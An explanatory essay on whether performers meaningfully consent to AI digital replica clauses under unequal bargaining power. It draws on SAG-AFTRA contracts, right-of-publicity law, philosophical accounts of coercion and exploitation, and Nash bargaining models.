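# Consent to AI replicas of performers under unequal bargaining power

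## What a performer grants in a digital replica licence

A digital replica is a computer-made imitation of a real person's voice or appearance in a performance the person did not give. Film studios use replicas to make an older actor look young or to finish a film after an actor's death, and software companies offer cloned celebrity voices that read text aloud. A company usually needs a living performer's permission for a replica, and it often asks for that permission in the contract for the job.

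Replicas were among the main grievances when SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors, went on strike in July 2023. The agreement that ended the strike set rules for consent, and a four-year successor tightened them. Members ratified the successor in 2026, with 91.4 per cent in favour according to Screen Daily. Under the 2023 rules, a producer could still refuse to hire an actor who would not agree to a replica, as the union told its members in *FAQs on AI*. Many other performers work under no union agreement. The dispute is over how much a performer's consent means when the producer can make the job depend on it.

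### How companies make replicas

Definitions of "digital replica" differ on whether the term means an output or the system that produces it, which affects what a performer grants in a licence. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines it as an output, specifically a video, image or audio recording that realistically but falsely depicts someone, with or without permission and by any digital technique. New York's statute on replica contracts, which FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Obligations Law* reproduces, also requires that a layperson could not readily tell the simulation from the real voice or likeness. Makena Binker Cosen, a lawyer writing in the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts' *Deepfakes* (2026), uses the term for a persistent, reusable system that produces such outputs and stays tied to one identifiable person. Permission to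 use one output covers a finished scene, while permission to use the system covers every scene anyone later makes with it. A studio that scans an actor and keeps the data has the system.

With living actors, the work often starts from a scan. Alexandra Curren, in *Digital Replicas* (2023), describes three-dimensional scanning that takes seconds and records a person in enough detail for a studio to animate the figure as it likes. One effects company, Digital Domain, advertises detail down to single hairs, pores and the blood flow under the skin. Cloning a voice takes even less material. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, asks for ten to thirty seconds of audio, as Binker Cosen notes. Such a short sample can work because cloning companies start from a speech model that already captures how human voices work in general, and the sample only adjusts that model towards one speaker. Someone then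 types a sentence and the cloned voice reads it.

Some replicas need no scanning session. Curren's example is James Dean, who died in 1955 and whom producers cast in a Vietnam War film in 2019. They planned to lay imagery built from old footage and photographs over a stand-in, with another actor supplying the voice. Producers can also replicate living performers from existing footage. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the 2026 union agreement covers "no scan" replicas, which a producer builds from photography already shot for the picture, and applies the same consent rules to them as to scanned ones. The union calls both kinds "employment-based" replicas, as opposed to "independently created" ones, which the producer did not make by employing the performer on that production. Declining a scan therefore does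 not rule out a replica, since anyone with enough footage of the actor can try to make one.

A replica also differs from a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that nobody would recognise as any real performer. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that he sees very little difference in what the two can do, but that a replica is based on a real performer, whom the producer must pay and get consent from.

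### Four permissions under one signature

A performer who signs a replica clause can grant four separate permissions: to capture her, to create a replica from the captured material, to use the replica in a particular work, and to train AI on the recordings. She might sensibly grant some and withhold others, but contracts do not always allow this.

Capture means the scan or the recording session. It requires the performer's body and time, so it is the one step she can physically refuse. Under the 2023 film and television rules, a producer must ask at least 48 hours before a scan, or at hiring if she is hired later than that, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024). The 2026 agreement also requires the producer to have an "articulable business reason" for the scan, though the producer need not volunteer it.

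Creation means using the captured material to build a replica that can perform. Footage of an actor can sit in an archive for years without anyone building a replica from it. A studio might also build one solely in case an actor dies during the shoot, and never use it.

A performer gives permission to use a replica in a particular work. The film and television agreement requires a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and the producer must ask again for a different project or for a use that departs from the description. For the 2024 film *Here*, for example, the company Metaphysic made younger versions of Tom Hanks and Robin Wright with both actors' permission, for one known story and purpose.

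Permission to train a general model differs from the other permissions because the result need not resemble the performer. Fitting a speech model to her voice is part of creating the replica, whereas adding her recordings to a general model improves the voices it produces for every customer. Binker Cosen finds that consumer replica platforms often ask for both permissions at sign-up, and that a customer who later wants to keep the replica but withdraw the training permission may have no way to do it. Deleting the replica may leave the general model unchanged, and an outsider can hardly check. Union protection is also weakest for training. SAG-AFTRA told members that it could not win a ban on training in 2023. Under the 2026 agreement, producers must notify the union, and meet to discuss the deal on request, if they license performances for money to an unaffiliated company to train a public,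 commercial AI system. The Association of Talent Agents lists no requirement to ask the performers.

### Licence, assignment and the right of publicity

In American law, a digital replica licence mainly grants use of the performer's right of publicity, which in many states is the right to control uses of one's name, likeness or voice. The Copyright Office found that many state laws cover only commercial uses such as advertising, that Ohio exempts dramatic and audiovisual works, and that a few states, including Alaska and Maryland, have no right of publicity in statute or case law. In the same Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts issue, however, Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, finds some version of the right in almost every state, because she includes the older privacy claim against appropriating someone's identity.

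Under California's common-law right of publicity, a performer must prove that the defendant used her identity to its advantage without her consent, and that she was injured. A studio that makes a digital replica of her speak new lines therefore risks a lawsuit if she has not signed a replica clause. The clause lets the studio answer that she consented, so her claim lacks a required element.

A performer can either license or assign the right to replicate her. A licence lets someone else use the right on stated terms while she keeps it, whereas an assignment transfers it to them. A performer who has licensed her voice can license it again to others, unless she promised exclusivity, and can sue a licensee who exceeds the terms. A performer who has assigned the right can do neither, and might have to ask the new owner before selling her own voice to an advertiser. Rothman notes that Tennessee's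 statute makes these rights freely assignable. The Copyright Office recommended that a federal law let people license their replica rights, within limits, but not assign them outright.

The distinction between a licence and an assignment narrows when the licence has no limits. Rothman has warned against broad licences that give someone else long-term and extensive control of a person's identity. If a licence covers every project forever, the performer can still license a rival studio and sue strangers who copy her, which is more than she could do after an assignment. But she has almost nothing left to enforce against the licensee.

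Under the union contracts, the employer owns all materials from an actor's work on a picture, including the replica, but needs her consent to use the replica in another project. Where no contract term requires that consent, copyright law may leave her little recourse. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a copyright holder could license a singer's recording for use in a new one without asking her again, and that copyright law overrode her state publicity claim.

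### Neither a recording nor a day's work

Screen actors routinely let a studio keep and reuse what it films. A replica licence grants more, because it lets the studio produce words and gestures that did not exist when the performer signed. An editor can cut a recording and a distributor can sell it in a new country, but the words and gestures in it are still ones she performed. As Binker Cosen points out, a person contributes once, and the system can go on producing new material in that person's voice or appearance with no fixed end.

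The boundary is not always clear, since ordinary post-production also alters performances. The 2023 agreement let producers make digital alterations without fresh consent so long as they stayed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The 2026 agreement counts only a script that the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene, so a later rewrite cannot widen the permission. The union's commercials contract instead lists alterations that need separate written consent, including changing the performer's hair colour, mouth movements or voice, and showing her nude. According to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025), however, the producer need not ask again if the original agreement already included that consent, so a performer can give up this protection when she first signs.

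A replica also differs from labour. An actor at work can object to a line, ask for another take, or walk off the set and bear the consequences, but the studio can use her replica in a scene whether or not she is present or willing. In its 2024 bulletin, SAG-AFTRA conceded that a producer who had obtained consent before a strike could keep using the replica during it, within the limits of that consent. The 2026 agreement instead bars producers from using a replica during a strike wherever the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work.

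Even so, several rules price the replica as if it were work. New York's statute covers replicas used "in place of work the individual would otherwise have performed in person". The commercials contract sets a minimum of 1.5 times the session fee, plus use and holding fees, for each commercial in which a replica gives a performance the actor would otherwise have given. A performer who signs a licence with no pay beyond the first day gives away something that has a minimum price elsewhere in the same industry.

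### The example rider

Suppose an actor takes a one-day speaking part in a film at scale, the minimum pay under a union agreement. On the morning of the shoot an assistant hands her a rider, a separate document added to her contract. The wording is invented:

> The performer agrees to be scanned. The studio may use the resulting digital replica in any project, in any medium, in perpetuity. The performer's pay for the day is full payment for these rights.

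The rider grants outright the rights to capture the performer's likeness and create a replica from it, and the right to use the replica in any work or medium, with no time limit. It has no term on AI training, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether "any project" covers it. The rider is in form a licence, so the performer keeps her right of publicity and may license her likeness elsewhere. It also has no term on what happens if she declines.

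Actors have described similar situations. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) says that before the 2023 contract producers "could and did" make scanning a condition of employment, though less openly than now. It promised members an end to last-minute demands on set. The union's film agreements since 2023 would forbid this rider because it comes too late, describes no particular use and covers other projects without fresh consent. The example leaves out those protections to show what her signature does by itself.

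When a star is offered the same rider, her lawyer receives it weeks before filming and can strike out "any project", ask for a fee, or advise her to turn the film down. She may still agree to a replica, as Tom Hanks and Robin Wright did for *Here*, but for a particular film whose script she has read.

A background actor can find a replica clause on the voucher for her day's work. SAG-AFTRA members have asked the union about vouchers that granted use of their "simulated likeness and voice". The union regards such language as void, but told them that no arbitrator had yet ruled on it. The production has little reason to negotiate with a single background actor, and the studio could reuse her scan in any number of crowd scenes.

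A non-union voice actor may take a job from a client she has met only online, record at home, and accept the replica clause as part of the client's standard terms. Because she is never scanned, she has no sign during the session that she is doing more than an ordinary recording. *Lehrman v. Lovo*, which Rothman discusses, is a similar case. Two voice actors sued a text-to-speech company that they say paid them for recordings "for research purposes only", then cloned their voices and offered them to customers. In 2025 a federal court in New York let their claims under the state's privacy and publicity statute go ahead.

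Rothman calls such cases "deceptively-authorized" because the law may treat the use as permitted even though the person depicted never knowingly approved it. Conversely, a court can refuse to enforce a clause that someone understood and wanted to sign. So for the actor given a rider on the morning of the shoot, we need to ask both whether her signature is consent and whether it should bind her.

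## When agreement counts as voluntary consent

Consent makes permissible what would otherwise wrong someone. For example, an operation that counts as treatment when the patient agrees to it is an assault without her permission. Similarly, a studio that makes a replica of an actor without her consent takes something she is entitled to withhold. Philosophers usually hold that consent is valid only if the person is capable of deciding, has the relevant information, and decides voluntarily.

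Adult performers' capacity to consent is seldom in doubt, but it is often doubtful that they knew what they were agreeing to. The voice artist Greg Marston signed a contract in 2005 that, unknown to him, permitted unlimited AI use of his voice, according to *Not My Voice!* (2024), a survey of harms from speech generators. Mike Cooper and Remie Clarke had the same experience with contracts they signed in 2016 and 2020. A voice actor in the study *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) found out only afterwards that an exhibit to an audiobook contract allowed voice replication. These performers signed contracts without agreeing, in any ordinary sense, to the uses the contracts allowed.

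The harder case is the actor who reads the rider, understands it, dislikes it and signs because she needs the job. Nobody has deceived her. But a robbery victim may also know all the facts and act on a real preference for her life over her wallet, as *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance* points out, and nobody thinks that she consents to the robbery. An argument that the actor does not consent either runs as follows:

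1. Consent must be voluntary.
2. A choice that someone makes because she has no acceptable alternative is not voluntary.
3. A performer with little power has no acceptable alternative to signing.
4. So her signature is not consent.

### What "voluntary" has to mean

Almost everyone accepts that consent must be voluntary, but "voluntary" has weaker and stronger senses. Thomas Hobbes held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", and he seems to have thought that acting from fear is still acting voluntarily. For Bernard Williams, an act was voluntary if the agent intended it and it resulted from whatever deliberation she did. The actor with the rider passes both tests, since she weighs the clause against a day's pay and picks the pay. But the robbery victim passes them too, so neither test distinguishes valid consent from invalid.

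The argument needs a stronger sense of "voluntary", in which a lack of alternatives can make an agreement involuntary and consent must still be voluntary. Philosophers disagree about whether such a sense exists. Some judge voluntariness by what the other party does, usually whether they make a threat. Others judge it by the person's options, regardless of who is responsible for them.

### Threats and offers

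The modern debate about coercion builds on Robert Nozick's 1969 essay. In the simplified version of his account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a coercer wants to stop someone from doing something, credibly tells her he will make it less attractive, and succeeds partly because she wants to avoid that consequence. In a replica negotiation, the studio wants to stop the actor from refusing, and the consequence of refusing is losing the job.

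Ordinary sales have the same structure, however. A customer who decides not to pay a travel agent also faces an unwelcome consequence, since the agent won't provide the holiday. To tell the agent from the robber, Nozick and many later writers compare the consequence of refusing with a baseline, the situation the person would normally be in. The robber makes a threat because refusing leaves the person worse off than this baseline, while the agent makes an offer because refusing does not. On the usual view, only threats coerce, so the travel agent's customer is not coerced.

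Nozick judged whether a proposal is a threat by comparing it with what would normally happen, but "normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. The slave would be better off than on a usual day, but the proposal is still a threat because nobody should beat him at all. Where the two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer. The choice matters for replicas because some producers already required scans before 2023. If the baseline is what usually happens, the demand looks less like a threat as more studios make it, even though being common does not make a practice acceptable.

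In his 1987 book *Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer set two tests for whether a proposal is coercive. First, it must be a threat, judged against a moral baseline: if the other person refuses, the proposer will leave her worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights. Second, she must have no reasonable choice but to give in.

Under Wertheimer's threat test, the timing of the rider matters. If a studio sends it to an actor before casting, the rider is an offer, because she has no right to the part and the studio may give it to someone else. But the actor in the example already has a contract when the assistant hands her the rider. If refusing means going home unpaid, the studio is threatening to break a promise. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American law professor Robert Hale imagined almost the same demand, from a man who wants a thousand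 dollars to do what he has already contracted to do. Hale believed that most people would call it a threat.

The reasonable-choice test is harder to meet. Many actors could manage without a day's pay at scale, and this one might recover it later from the studio, whereas the licence is permanent. With an hour to think, she might sensibly go home. But she has a few minutes, no lawyer and a crew waiting, and Wertheimer leaves the judgement to context. The case for calling her coerced is good if she needs the day's pay for rent and weak otherwise.

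### How the law changes what counts as a threat

The morning rider is a threat because the actor already has an enforceable contract. Hale argued more generally that property law helps create the hardship that drives a worker to accept a job, because someone who turns down every employer may not eat food or farm land that others own. Workers can press back by withholding their labour, and Hale thought that people's incomes depend on the relative strength of these opposing powers.

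The law gives both performers and studios bargaining power over replicas. A right of publicity gives a performer control over the use of her likeness, so she has less to withhold in a state without one. An employer's freedom to choose whom it hires lets a studio refuse to cast her unless she agrees to a replica. If a legislature banned that condition, a studio that said "no scan, no part" would be threatening to violate her rights, even though its words and her need for work were the same as before.

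Wertheimer can avoid tying the baseline to current law by asking what the performer ought to have. But he must first decide whether she is morally entitled to compete for acting work without giving up control of her likeness. People will see a demand for that control as a threat if they think she has this entitlement and as an offer if they don't, so calling the demand coercive cannot help them decide whether she has it.

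Hale noticed this circularity and preferred to use the word without moral judgement. The drawback is that nearly every bargain becomes coercive, including one where an actor refuses to let a studio scan her until it pays more. Matt Zwolinski, who describes the argument's revival on both left and right in *Are Markets Coercive?*, would keep a descriptive idea of coercion and then judge how much each instance matters by the importance of the options lost, the alternatives left, and how directly one person controls another. The rider is troubling mainly for the importance of what the performer gives up, since it covers what she will appear to say and do for the rest of her life. The control is less direct because nobody takes control of her body, and the alternatives left vary by performer.

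### When nobody makes a threat

Nozick held that a worker with only bad options still chooses voluntarily if the people who narrowed her options acted within their rights. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argues that his account contains fatal mistakes. Her own definition, which Colburn (2008) sets out in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, does not depend on rights. A choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard such as well-being. Olsaretti's example is Daisy, who lives in a city surrounded by desert and stays because the journey out would kill her. Daisy is free to leave because nobody prevents her, but she does not stay voluntarily.

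Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options as well as freedom from coercion and manipulation. He gives the example of a woman alone on an island with a wild animal that constantly hunts her. No one coerces her, but every choice she makes is about survival, so she does not direct her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* places Raz among the philosophers who judge coercion by a moral baseline. He could therefore hold that a studio does not coerce an actor and still think that she lacks autonomy because of her circumstances.

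If Olsaretti is right, we can set aside whether the studio made a threat or an offer and ask why the actor signed. Colburn adds that the actor's beliefs matter. He describes a bank manager, Hilda, who opens a safe because she thinks a robber's gun is loaded when it is empty. Hilda has an acceptable alternative, but she acts non-voluntarily because she doesn't know she has one. If the actor signs because she wrongly assumes she will lose the part if she declines the rider, she is in Hilda's position, even though the studio never planned to drop her and nobody threatened her.

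The economist Anthony de Jasay objected, in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, that acceptability is a matter of degree, while Olsaretti needs a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable alternatives. This makes borderline cases hard to judge, but not clear ones like Daisy's, because her alternative is death, which would be unacceptable wherever the line is plausibly drawn.

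Medical consent is a bigger problem for the argument. Someone with cancer may accept an unpleasant treatment only because the alternative is to let the disease progress. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* uses this case to show that a lack of alternatives does not by itself invalidate consent. If it did, treating such patients would be assault. So either the patient's choice is voluntary, or consent can be valid without being voluntary in Olsaretti's sense. Either way, the four-step argument fails as it stands.

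*The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, Olsaretti's response to Colburn, makes voluntariness a condition for holding people responsible for their choices. A surgeon relies on a patient's permission on the day of the operation, when she wants it to go ahead, whereas a perpetual licence is meant to let a studio rely on an actor's signature years after she has stopped wanting it to. The actor's lack of alternatives might therefore be a good reason not to hold her to "in perpetuity", even if the scan itself was permissible.

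The surrogacy paper suggests another repair, which is that a lack of options does invalidate consent when other people's coercion caused it, as when an assailant threatens to kill you unless you "donate" a kidney to his sister. David Zimmerman made a similar point about employment. If an employer on an island offers a destitute man a pittance, and the man is stuck there only because the employer stops anyone from building boats, Zimmerman would call the offer coercive. Studios would resemble that employer if they agreed among themselves not to hire anyone who refused a replica, but not if they merely benefited from a crowded profession.

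Joan McGregor thought it did not matter how the weaker party came to be weak. In her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one when it takes advantage of her dependence on it and of its power to influence whether she suffers some serious evil. That would cover a performer who gets nearly all her work from one company, even if the company did nothing to make her dependent.

Some hard bargaining must be legitimate, however. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* observes that essentially all voluntary agreements come with conditions, including ones the other side would rather reject. Kiener (2023) asks instead whether the way one party obtained the other's consent fits principles of justification between the two. This kind of test suits the rider well because it can distinguish the actor's situation from the patient's. The surgeon cannot treat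 the cancer without operating, but the studio can film a day's scene without acquiring a perpetual replica.

### Whether leaving the profession is an acceptable alternative

The remaining premise is that a performer with little power has no acceptable alternative to signing. *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance* describes two extreme positions on a similar question, whether insurers coerce customers into sharing data. One is that people are coerced whenever a company makes their data a condition of any benefit. The other is that they are never coerced if they can walk away without significant harm. Applied to replica clauses in job offers, the first position would make all of them coercive and the second almost none.

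The actor with the rider can refuse one job and look for another, usually at a modest loss. The premise becomes plausible only if most employers ask for the same rights, so that always refusing means giving up acting. Colburn gives a reason to doubt it even then. He argues that a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol because drinking will eventually kill him does so voluntarily, since one more drink probably would not kill him. By the same reasoning, an actor who refuses today's rider loses one day's work, so her signature today is voluntary even if always refusing would end her career.

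That result suits a single contract better than a career. An actor could sign fifty riders, each voluntarily, without ever having had the option of a career without riders. The drinker who keeps refusing at least ends up with a good option. The actor who always refuses ends up outside her profession, and what matters is how bad that is for her.

Colburn counts an option as unacceptable only if it would do the person serious harm, more than anyone could reasonably expect her to bear. An option isn't unacceptable just because another is much better. Most people who leave acting find other work, and by this standard leaving is acceptable for them even if they hate the new work. But Colburn also counts the well-being of people whose interests the person treats as her own. Leaving might therefore be unacceptable for a fifty-year-old voice actor with children to support and no other trade, but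 not for a younger colleague with a second job. So some performers who sign a form have an acceptable alternative and others who sign the same form do not, and the studio may not know which is which.

Refusing to license a voice may not protect a performer's career. *Not My Voice!* reports that foreign voice-cloning companies were leaving Latin American voice actors without work or income. A voice actor there who refuses could still lose work to a clone of someone else's voice.

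### Voluntary and still unfair

A voluntary deal can still wrong the performer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen even when both sides gain. If a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, the hiker is better off than without the water but worse off than if the price had been fair.

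A fair price is hard to define. If it had to split the gains equally, a hiker who values her life at a million dollars and buys a bottle of water to save it would count as the exploiter, because she gets nearly all the gain. Wertheimer proposed the price that the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side exploits the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. Hillel Steiner thought that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, so in his view a background actor whose pay is low only because thousands of people want the work is not exploited. Robert Goodin disagreed because he thought the duty to protect vulnerable people holds whatever made them vulnerable.

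The rider looks unfair by Wertheimer's test. It makes the day's pay "full payment", so an actor on scale earns the same whether or not she gives up the replica rights, and the studio gets them for nothing. The studio presumably asks for them because it expects them to be valuable, and in a competitive market without pressure a rival would offer to pay something for them. Benjamin Ferguson's account also requires that an exploiter believes, or ought to believe, that his gain wrongs the other person. A studio that asks every performer for perpetual rights, and drops the demand whenever a lawyer objects, has reason to suspect that it is wronging them.

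It is hard to explain how a client who exploits the voice actor by hiring her on poor terms can behave worse than one who never contacts her. The client who never contacts her does her no wrong, and the one who hires her leaves her better off, since she prefers the job with the clause to no job. The puzzle rests on the non-worseness claim, which holds that dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with her, provided that you had a right not to deal with her, that both of you gain and consent, and that nobody else suffers.

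Defenders of the claim compare people who sell generators at inflated prices after a disaster with people who stay at home. We rarely blame those who stay at home, although they help nobody. One response is to blame them more, but this does little for the voice actor, because a client has no general duty to hire strangers. A better response is that dealing with people creates new duties toward them. I need not offer you a lift, but if I do, I may not leave you halfway there. Similarly, a client may have no duty to hire the voice actor but still have a duty to treat her fairly if it does.

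The conditions in the claim also exclude some of the cases. A studio that hands an actor a rider on the morning of the shoot has already hired her, so it no longer has a right not to deal with her. The rider only makes her worse off than she was with the job she had already secured. Replicas can also harm people who never agreed to them. If a production reuses one background actor's scan to fill later crowd scenes, it may hire fewer extras.

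Ferguson now argues in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* that unfairness cannot be what makes exploitation wrong, though most philosophers who write about exploitation think it is. If he is right, critics of the rider need to identify some other fault, such as the studio's use of its power over her. Nicholas Vrousalis's account would support that objection, since it holds that exploiters enrich themselves by dominating others. Richard Arneson replies that profiting from someone's need, as a sandwich seller does with hungry customers, is wrong only if the terms are unfair.

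Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, defends the view that a job can be wrongfully exploitative even though third parties should leave the arrangement alone, because the worker consents and benefits. Wertheimer saw a case for intervention where the stronger party would still make the deal on terms better for the weaker party. A production that needs an actor on set that morning would probably film her without the rider. But if cloning terms were banned, a client that wants a voice mainly to clone it would have no reason to hire the voice actor, and she would lose the job.

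### Agreeing to uses that nobody can foresee

The rider covers "any project, in any medium, in perpetuity", so nobody can tell the performer what she is agreeing to. Medical researchers have debated a similar problem for decades, because they can use stored tissue and health records in studies that nobody has designed yet. An ethics committee member interviewed for *Ethical issues in the export, storage and reuse of human biological samples* asked, "How can that be consenting to something that I don't know."

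A person can, however, knowingly accept uncertainty. Someone who lends a friend her car for the summer does not know where it will go, but the loan is still valid. *Open consent, biobanking and data protection law* recounts that volunteers for the Personal Genome Project agreed to unrestricted disclosure of information whose content nobody could predict. *Emerging ethical issues regarding digital health data* concludes that such permission may be ethical even if it falls short of "truly informed" consent. There is therefore no general reason why a person could not agree to an open-ended range of uses, as long as she understands how wide the range is.

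Research institutions also attach safeguards to open-ended permission. Under broad consent, which US regulations have allowed since 2018, people agree once to future, unspecified research. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* explains that an ethics committee then usually reviews each new use. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* distinguishes this from blanket consent, which has no limits. Broad consent typically restricts the kinds of research and may let people withdraw. Critics object that it can last for up to thirty years in Europe, long enough for laws, research practices and the person's own values to change. The rider asks for blanket consent, because it has no restriction on use, no reviewer and no right to withdraw. It also has no end date.

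The unknown uses of a replica are also more personal than those of a tissue sample. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that listeners attribute a cloned voice's new statements to a person who never made them, whereas an unexpected study on a tissue sample does not make the donor appear to say anything. An actor might accept, at twenty-five, whatever roles her replica may play and be appalled by some of them at fifty. Other long contracts also bind people's future selves, but a mortgage borrower can read the terms of her debt, while the rider lets the studio decide later which uses the actor has agreed to.

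If a performer signs a replica agreement in a few minutes on set, her consent plausibly covers the uses she had in mind, such as finishing the film, and perhaps similar ones. To treat it as consent to an advertisement or a sex scene twenty years later, the studio would have to show that she understood she was agreeing to that too.

### The four performers

The theories give different answers because they ask different questions about the same signature.

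| Question | Actor in a one-day part | Star | Background actor | Non-union voice actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hiring side threaten to violate her rights? | Yes, if refusing costs her the promised pay | No | Yes, if she must sign to collect pay she has earned | No |
| Does it exploit her dependence on it? | Seldom | No | Seldom | Yes, if it provides most of her work |
| Does she sign for lack of an acceptable alternative? | Seldom, over one day's work | No | Seldom, over one day's work | Yes, if most clients ask and she has no other trade |
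| Are the terms unfair? | Yes | Not if she negotiates | Probably | Probably |
| Does she know what she is permitting? | No | Yes, if her lawyer narrows it | No | No |

The theories disagree most about the one-day actor and the voice actor. Wertheimer's theory is more favourable to the actor, because the studio demands something extra for a job it has already promised her. It gives the voice actor no complaint, since her client was free to hire someone else and she saw the standard terms before she accepted. Olsaretti's theory tends to reverse the order, because the actor loses a day's work if she refuses, while the voice actor may lose her living. A client that hid the clause or lied about it would wrong the voice actor under any of these theories, but an honest client with harsh terms wrongs her only if we take into account her circumstances or the fairness of the price.

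The background actor's position depends on when she signs the voucher. If she signs before she starts work, the production is offering her a day's employment on bad terms. If she signs afterwards in order to be paid, the production is withholding money she has earned until she gives up something else, which is a threat even though the sum is small. Whether the threat also coerces her depends on whether she can get the money without signing, for instance through the union.

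The star chooses voluntarily under every theory except those that count an overwhelming temptation as coercion. Joel Feinberg's theory does, because he measured coercion by the pressure on a person's will. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* takes the opposite view, using the example of someone who badly needs money and is offered a million pounds for a sofa. The offer is very hard to refuse, but it does not take control of the decision as a threat of violence does, and the sale is valid. A star who accepts an enormous fee for the unedited rider is in much the same position, except that she does not know what she has sold.

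## Bargaining power and the price of a replica clause

A star's lawyer can strike "any project" from the rider, while an actor in a one-day part may sign it as it stands. Economists trace the difference to outside options, which are what each side gets without a deal. Bargaining power, a party's ability to move the terms in its favour, grows as its own outside option improves or the other side's gets worse. A studio that can recast a small part within hours loses little if the actor refuses the rider, but one that has raised money on an actor's name may lose the film.

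### How outside options set a price

The usual way to turn outside options into a price is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It applies when two parties can gain by cooperating and must agree how to divide the gain. The parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured from that party's outside option. Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the parties leave no gain unclaimed, parties in identical positions get identical shares, the units in which each party measures its gains make no difference, and removing deals that the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome.

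For the rider, let V be what the performer's work is worth to the producer, P the producer's outside option and A the performer's. Let B be what the rider adds for the producer and C what it costs the performer in lost work and lost control. If the fee is F, the performer gains F − C − A and the producer gains V + B − F − P. The product of the two is largest when they are equal, which gives:

> F = A + C + ½(V + B − C − A − P)

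The fee compensates the performer for their outside option and the cost of the rider, then adds half of the remaining gain. The equal split assumes that both sides can wait equally long for a deal. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, where the sides take turns making offers, the less patient side gets the smaller share, so an actor with rent due would get less than the formula predicts.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a film will bring the studio $10 million with a particular star, before her fee, and $4 million with the best replacement, after the replacement's fee. The star could make $2 million on another film. Without the rider, the formula gives her $4 million, and each side is $2 million better off than with no deal.

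The rider is worth $1 million to the studio and costs the star $3 million, since a studio that holds her replica can make films that compete with hers. With the rider, the formula gives a fee of $6 million. The studio would pay $2 million extra for a clause worth $1 million to it, and the star would be left with $3 million after the cost. Both do better without the rider, so they drop it.

A narrower clause can be worth signing. If the star lets the studio only make her look younger in this one film, the permission might still be worth $1 million to the studio but cost her $200,000. Her fee rises to $4.6 million, and each side is $400,000 better off than with no clause.

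Keanu Reeves's contracts include something like the reverse of the rider. According to The Independent's *Keanu Reeves reveals unusual CGI clause in his contracts*, he told Wired that filmmakers had once added a digital tear to his face, and confirmed that he later had a clause against digital changes to his performances, though he does not mind an editor removing a blink. The interviewer's question, reproduced in UBC's *Keanu Reeves Contracts Ban Digital Editing and Thoughts on Deepfakes*, described the clause as barring manipulation without his "say-so", so he can still agree to a particular change. The formula helps explain why a studio would accept this, since asking him first is a small burden compared with what it could lose if he refused to work with it.

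For the day player, suppose a hundred equally suitable actors want a one-day part worth $5,000 to the producer, and each could earn $200 elsewhere that day. The producer can always hire another of them for $200 and keep $4,800, so there is no gain to split with any particular actor, and the formula gives a fee of $200. The rider is worth $300 to the producer but would cost any of the actors $800. An actor would want $1,000 to work and sign, but the producer would pay at most $500, because it can hire someone without the rider for $200. Nobody signs, so the day player is badly paid but keeps control of her likeness.

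A weak bargaining position therefore explains low pay better than it explains wasteful clauses. But the formula reaches this result by assuming that fees can move freely, that both sides know what the rider is worth and what it costs, and that a dollar matters equally to both. An actor behind on rent may care more about $200 today than about a much larger loss in ten years. Nobody can put a reliable figure on "any project, in any medium, in perpetuity". In union work, fees cannot fall below scale.

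### When pay cannot fall

Suppose scale for the day is $1,200. The producer must pay that to whoever it hires, so the part is now worth $1,000 more to each actor than her alternative. All hundred still want it, but they can no longer undercut one another on pay, so they compete on the other terms. An actor who accepts the rider gets $1,200, but the rider costs her $800, which leaves her $400. She signs because that is still twice what she would earn elsewhere. The producer gains only $300 from the rider, so together they are $500 worse off than if she had worked at scale without it.

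This complicates the case that the rider is unfair. The studio pays nothing for the replica rights, yet the actor ends up with $400, compared with $200 in a competitive market without scale. If a fair price is a competitive price, as Wertheimer proposed, she has no complaint about the package as a whole. She has a complaint only if scale is the least she should get for the day's work alone. That seems the better reading, because a minimum does not protect performers very well if employers can recover it through other clauses.

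The economic analysis here draws on research into noncompete agreements, which bar workers from joining or starting a competing business after they leave an employer. Johnson and Lipsitz (2017), in *Why are Low-Wage Workers Signing Noncompete Agreements?*, modelled a competitive labour market in which the clause benefits the employer and imposes a cost on the worker. When pay can adjust freely, employers use the clause only if the benefit exceeds the cost. When pay cannot fall far enough, they may use it even if the cost is greater, because it transfers value from the worker in place of a pay cut. Once workers are so plentiful that the last employer to hire would not hire without the clause, every employer uses it, even those that could have hired without it.

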